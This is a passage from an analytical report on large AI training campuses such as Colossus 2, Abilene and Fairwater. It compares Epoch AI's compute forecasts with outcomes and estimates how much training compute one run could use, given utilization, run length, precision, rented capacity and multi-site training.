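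Cedar Rapids, an Iowa campus by the developer QTS that Epoch AI speculatively assigns to Meta, would now have half the trend value in November 2027, below the 90% prediction interval of about 3.3 to 6.4 million H100e for that date. (Epoch AI gives the upper end, and the lower end follows from the interval's symmetry on a logarithmic scale.) Hyperion would be near the lower edge of the interval in January 2028.

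The revised projection for Cedar Rapids also depends heavily on Rubin. It assumes about 202,000 B300s and 197,000 Rubin chips. If these are all the chips on the campus, each Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100e, about 3.5 times as much as a Blackwell chip, and the Rubin chips provide 77% of the compute. If all of these chips were Blackwells, the campus's reference run would be only 6.9e27 FLOP, slightly below Abilene's.

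Most of Fairwater Wisconsin's planned expansion will also probably come after 2027. The campus has one operating building, with 446,000 H100e and a reference run of 3.1e27 FLOP, and Epoch AI expects the second in February. Microsoft replaced its original plan for the rest of the site with a nine-building design, and crews were still grading the land in May 2026. Epoch AI assumes construction will take two years from that point.

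If Musk gets 3 million H100e running at Colossus 2 in January 2027, the site would be well above the top of the prediction interval, which is about 2.2 million H100e. Hyperion would be the first campus in the table to overtake it.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates. Where necessary, it converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by Epoch AI's default ratios (1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 1.4 for SpaceX). For Abilene, the table uses 147 MW per building.

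| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Reached in late March (1.09 GW) |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Reached between early April and mid-June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not reached (0.76 GW) |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached (0.81 GW) |
| Abilene | July 2026 | Reached around November 1 (1.18 GW) |

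All five forecasts were too early. Three campuses reached 1 GW roughly two to four months late, and Prometheus is at least six months late. Fairwater Atlanta may never reach 1 GW, since Epoch AI projects no further growth. Using 1.4 for Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta as well would raise their figures to 0.95 and 0.89 GW, still below 1 GW.

Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle also reached 1 GW before Colossus 2, although Musk and SemiAnalysis had called Colossus 2 the first site of that size.

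More recent forecasts were also too high. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have 1.0 million H100e by October, but its late November estimate was 770,000. It expected Cedar Rapids to have 990,000 by mid-November, which would have made it the third-largest campus in the world, but it isn't in the top five. Estimates of existing capacity can also be too high. In April, Epoch AI counted four operating buildings at Abilene when only two were running.

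The forecasts of size were more accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful campus of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. That figure is 5% below Epoch's latest estimate.

The projected sizes for 2027 seem more reliable than the dates. A three-month delay, typical of the campuses that reached 1 GW, would move Goodnight and Cedar Rapids into 2028. Colossus 2 would then be the largest campus for all of 2027, even on Epoch AI's slower schedule.

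## How much of a campus one training run can use

The reference run at Colossus 2 comes to 1.0e28 FLOP, assuming SpaceX commits every chip to one model for 100 days, at 40% utilization and in 8-bit arithmetic. Full use of the campus and 40% utilization both look optimistic, but the run could easily last longer than 100 days.

### Utilization

The 40% figure fits the older H100 better than the chips that replaced it. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports results for Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, on up to 2,304 H100s. Utilization was about 54% at 16 bits and 43% at 8 bits, and it hardly changed as the cluster grew from 576 chips to 2,304. When Meta trained the model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, it got 41% at 16 bits, and 38% in a later phase with longer texts, which need more communication between chips.

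These figures leave out time lost to failures. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, although the run still made progress more than 90% of the time. With 10% downtime, the 41% figure would fall to 37% over the whole run. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on all of Colossus 2 (roughly 584,000 Blackwells) would be interrupted about every five minutes, so it would have to keep going while some chips were out of service.

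Many of the newest large models are also harder to train efficiently because they are mixtures of experts (MoE), in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. This saves arithmetic but adds communication, because tokens have to travel to the chips that hold their experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that matrix multiplication took about 70% of training time for Llama 3 405B, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model with 685 billion parameters.

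The reference run needs 2,000 teraFLOPS of useful work from each Blackwell chip, which is 40% of 5,000. The table compares that with published speeds and shows how much compute all of Colossus 2 would deliver in 100 days at each speed.

| Measurement | Useful teraFLOPS per chip | Colossus 2 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reference run (assumed) | 2,000 | 1.0e28 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB300, NVIDIA | 1,233 | 6.2e27 FLOP |
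| DeepSeek-V3 on GB200, NVIDIA | 1,048 | 5.3e27 FLOP |
| 1.2-trillion-parameter model on B300, Tao and colleagues | 858 | 4.3e27 FLOP |
| Beam pretraining on B300 | about 470 | 2.4e27 FLOP |

NVIDIA's benchmark results are 21% and 25% of the chips' 8-bit peak. NVIDIA has a strong incentive to tune its benchmarks well, so most developers probably do worse. However, the leading labs may have better software than anyone has published.

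Software updates can raise utilization quickly. Patel and Nishball found that updates alone raised 16-bit utilization on H100s from 34% to 54% during 2024, for a model the size of GPT-3. In *Mixture-of-Kittens*, Sul, Brown and colleagues (2026) sped up a production run on 512 GB300s by a factor of 1.41 by reorganizing how the experts compute and communicate. The same gain on top of NVIDIA's best result would bring utilization to about 35%, but the gains may not combine, since NVIDIA's software already includes similar optimizations. For an MoE model in 2026, 20–25% utilization seems a better guess than 40%.

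Some developers have apparently done much worse. Saleem writes in *SpaceX Rented Out Colossus 1 Over Its ‘Mish-Mash’ Of GPUs* that xAI used 11% of the FLOP available at Colossus 1. This could mean low utilization, idle chips or both.

### Reinforcement learning

All of these measurements except Saleem's are for pretraining-style work. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually follows pretraining, a model produces many attempts at tasks such as coding problems, a grader scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the work is therefore generating text, which uses chips quite differently from pretraining.

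During pretraining, a chip can process thousands of tokens of a text at once because the whole text already exists. But a model generates text one token at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory for each token. A GB300 reads 8 terabytes per second, so at peak speed it could do about 625 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each 8-bit parameter takes up one byte and needs only two operations per generated token, so the chip would have to generate more than 300 texts at the same time to keep its arithmetic units busy. An MoE model needs several times as many because each expert processes only some of the tokens.

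*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the cost and speed of generating text as limited by arithmetic, network bandwidth and latency (the delay before data arrives), as well as by memory bandwidth.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining and 5–20% for RL, though an appendix gives 1–10% for RL. Suppose a model generates text at 5% utilization and then trains on it at 25%. Training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, so generation would occupy about 62% of the time and the average utilization would be 12.5%. A run that spent half its time on this kind of RL and half on pretraining at 25% would get about 4.7e27 FLOP from Colossus 2 in 100 days, less than half of the reference total.

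Peak FLOP/s is also a poor guide to how much RL a campus can do. According to Epoch AI's list of recent publications, *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Run length

Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models and found that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that developers will reach this limit around May 2027 if current trends continue (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029).

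The limit exists because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose a run has to end on a fixed date, and chips and methods together improve by a factor of *g* per year. A run of *T* years then has a value proportional to

$$T \times g^{-T}, \quad \text{which is largest at } T = \frac{1}{\ln g}$$

Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 per year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35, so *g* is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 8.6 months. This simple calculation matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has an interval of 6 to 14 months. Faster progress shortens the best length, to 5.7 months if algorithms improve by a factor of 6 per year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

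Epoch AI's earlier report, *The Longest Training Run*, concluded that the best runs would probably last less than three months if developers couldn't upgrade their hardware during a run. Epoch AI now thinks developers can add new chips mid-run, with some engineering effort. At a campus like Colossus 2, which has grown more than fivefold since October 2025, a developer could start a run on the chips already operating and add others as they arrive.

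### Precision

Epoch AI's view that most frontier runs use 8-bit arithmetic is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it. Of the models Denain and Wu studied from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they found only one trained in 8 bits, MiniMax-M2. They assumed 16 bits wherever the developer didn't say otherwise, so they may have missed others.

Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles the H100's peak speed but raises its actual speed by less. In the Llama 3 405B benchmarks, the H100 reached 534 teraFLOPS in 16-bit (54% of peak) and 851 teraFLOPS in 8-bit (43% of peak), a 1.6-fold increase. A 16-bit run at Colossus 2 would therefore lose less compute than the reference formula implies.

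Training in 4 bits could raise the totals further, since Blackwell chips run 4-bit arithmetic at least twice as fast as 8-bit. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way on 10 trillion tokens. Its prediction error stayed close to an 8-bit version's throughout training, and its test results were similar except for slightly worse coding. But the model is far smaller than frontier models. More than a year later, *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared 4-bit methods on medium-sized models and left open whether the results hold for larger production runs. Counting on 4-bit training in an estimate for 2026 would be premature, but it could be common by late 2027.

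### The range for Colossus 2

The table varies these three assumptions for all 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2.

| Days | Utilization | Precision | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30% | 16-bit | 2.3e27 FLOP |
| 100 | 20% | 8-bit | 5.0e27 FLOP |
| 100 | 40% | 8-bit | 1.0e28 FLOP (reference run) |
| 180 | 25% | 8-bit | 1.1e28 FLOP |
| 180 | 50% | 8-bit | 2.3e28 FLOP |

The lowest and highest totals differ by a factor of ten, which is far more than the uncertainty about the number of chips. The reference total is still reasonable for a run on the whole campus, because a six-month run at 25% utilization slightly exceeds it.

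### Who else uses the chips

One run is much less likely to get the whole campus. Musk says Colossus 2 has buildings of 220,000 GB300s configured for training and another building configured for inference (running finished models for users). One training building would deliver 3.8e27 FLOP in the reference run, 38% of the campus total.

SpaceX also rents out a large part of its capacity. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes contracts with Anthropic for about 325,000 GPUs and with Google for about 110,000. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and Google pays $920 million. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the startup Reflection AI pays $150 million a month.

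Sources differ on where Anthropic's chips are. Saleem places them all at Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Measured AI also reports this, and attributes the smaller figure of 220,000 GPUs in early reports to counting only the capacity available in the first month. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 chips, which would leave 95,000 at Colossus 2.

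The next table estimates how much of Colossus 2 is left for SpaceX. It assumes that the rented chips there are Blackwells, that all the chips Google rents are there and running, and that Reflection pays the same price per chip as Google.

| User | Chips at Colossus 2 | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 95,000 | 240,000 |
| Google | 110,000 | 278,000 |
| Reflection | about 18,000 | 45,000 |
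| Left for SpaceX | about 361,000 | 912,000 |

The remaining chips could deliver 6.2e27 FLOP in the reference run if SpaceX used them for nothing else. But they also have to serve Grok to users and run classified work for the US military. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, has also used Colossus 2 for RL on its Composer model. Cursor began as an outside partner, but SpaceX has since bought it, so the table doesn't include its share.

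SpaceX could take some of this capacity back. After an initial period, either side can end the Anthropic and Reflection contracts with 90 days' notice, and the same will apply to Google's after December 31. But using all of Colossus 2 for a 100-day training run would mean giving up about $16 billion in rent, at Google's price of about $8,400 per chip per month. SpaceX already makes more than half its money from these rentals (Udinmwen, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, 2026).

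### Joining buildings into one run

A run that needs more than one building also needs a suitable network between them. A GB300 can send 900 gigabytes per second to any other chip in its 72-chip rack, but only 100 to chips outside the rack, according to Sul and colleagues. Training software therefore keeps the heaviest traffic, such as tokens sent to experts, inside a rack where possible.

Each building can instead hold a full copy of the model and process part of every batch of data. The buildings then combine their gradients, the directions in which to adjust the parameters, before starting the next batch. This method, called data parallelism, requires communication between buildings only once per batch, which is every few seconds in a very large run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* notes that Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings.

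The connection has to be very fast, because the gradients are as large as the model. For a hypothetical model with 72 trillion parameters, Epoch AI calculates that exchanging the gradients in about 0.22 seconds would take 6 petabits per second in each direction. A building with 220,000 chips could support that, because it has about 3,060 racks, each with 28.8 terabits per second of outside bandwidth by Epoch AI's figures. The link would use 7% of the total.

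Connecting that many chips in a single network is harder. According to Measured AI, NVIDIA's standard design for the type of network at Colossus 1 supports up to 100,000 GPUs, and a custom version supports up to 512,000. Colossus 2 now has more chips than either design supports, but a run could use several networks joined through data parallelism.

The main buildings at Colossus 2 are a few hundred feet apart, but Colossus 1 is over 8 miles away. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had latency problems when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other campuses. Distance alone can't explain this if SpaceX was using data parallelism. A signal crosses 10 miles of fiber in about 80 microseconds, which is negligible when each batch takes seconds. The site's aging network equipment and mix of chip generations, which Constantin also mentions,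 seem more likely causes. In synchronous training, slow chips hold up fast ones unless they get less work.

### What developers have trained so far

Known training runs have used far less compute than the largest campuses could deliver. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP. Colossus 2 could deliver that much compute in five days at the reference settings, or in ten days at 20% utilization.

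Models newer than Grok 4 have probably used more training compute, but their developers rarely publish enough to tell. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5 times per year since 2020. If that growth continues from Grok 4, the largest run in December 2026 would use roughly 5e27 FLOP, about half of Colossus 2's reference total.

Some reports describe what runs at Colossus 2. Measured AI wrote in mid-2026 that xAI was training Grok 5 there. Sul and colleagues, several of whom work at Cursor, say their software powers the training of Composer across "tens of thousands of GPUs". Even 100,000 GPUs would be only about a sixth of the chips now at Colossus 2.

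Past spending by OpenAI, the main user of Abilene, gives a rough idea of scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and that this would more than triple in 2026. About half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models used only 9.6% of its research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

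If those shares still hold, OpenAI's final runs in 2026 would together use about 58 million H100e-days, or 4.0e27 FLOP at the reference settings. A single reference run at Abilene would use 102 million H100e-days. This crude estimate suggests that giving one model all of Abilene for 100 days would be a sharp break with OpenAI's past practice.

In November 2025, Epoch AI extrapolated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. At the reference settings, that many would deliver 1.7e28 FLOP in 100 days. None of the campuses Epoch AI tracks should be that large by November 2027, although Colossus 2 would be if Musk meets his schedule. A longer run could make up the difference. Half of the 2.1 million H100e projected for Colossus 2 in March, running for 8.6 months, would deliver slightly more compute than 2.5 million H100e would in 100 days.

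### Training across several campuses

Developers can also combine campuses. Microsoft is linking its Fairwater sites, and Epoch AI quotes the company's plan for "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Fairwater Atlanta and the one operating building in Wisconsin together have about 1.2 million H100e, enough for a reference run of 8.3e27 FLOP. With the second Wisconsin building, due in February 2027, they could deliver 1.1e28 FLOP, slightly more than Colossus 2 can now.

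Epoch AI's study of decentralized training describes a much more extreme case, a hypothetical 10 GW network of 23 data centers next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of fiber. The network would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs and could complete a 5e28 FLOP run in about 100 days at 30% utilization.

With the largest batches that Epoch AI thinks would be efficient, each batch would take about 4.8 seconds. The data centers would then need about 0.22 seconds to exchange gradients, of which only 24 milliseconds is the delay from distance. Even if every chip were idle during the exchange, the run would take at most five extra days.

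The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, excluding about $150 billion for the chips.

The greater drawbacks of splitting a run across sites are practical. Every link adds a possible point of failure, and engineers have to coordinate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and schedules across all 23 sites. The owner would also need permits in many places. Future training methods might need more communication than long-distance links can provide, which would favor a single campus. RL favors multiple sites, because they can generate attempts separately without exchanging gradients for every batch.

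Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, and to spread runs across several sites once they need more than about 10 GW. Microsoft's plans suggest that some developers will do so well below that threshold.
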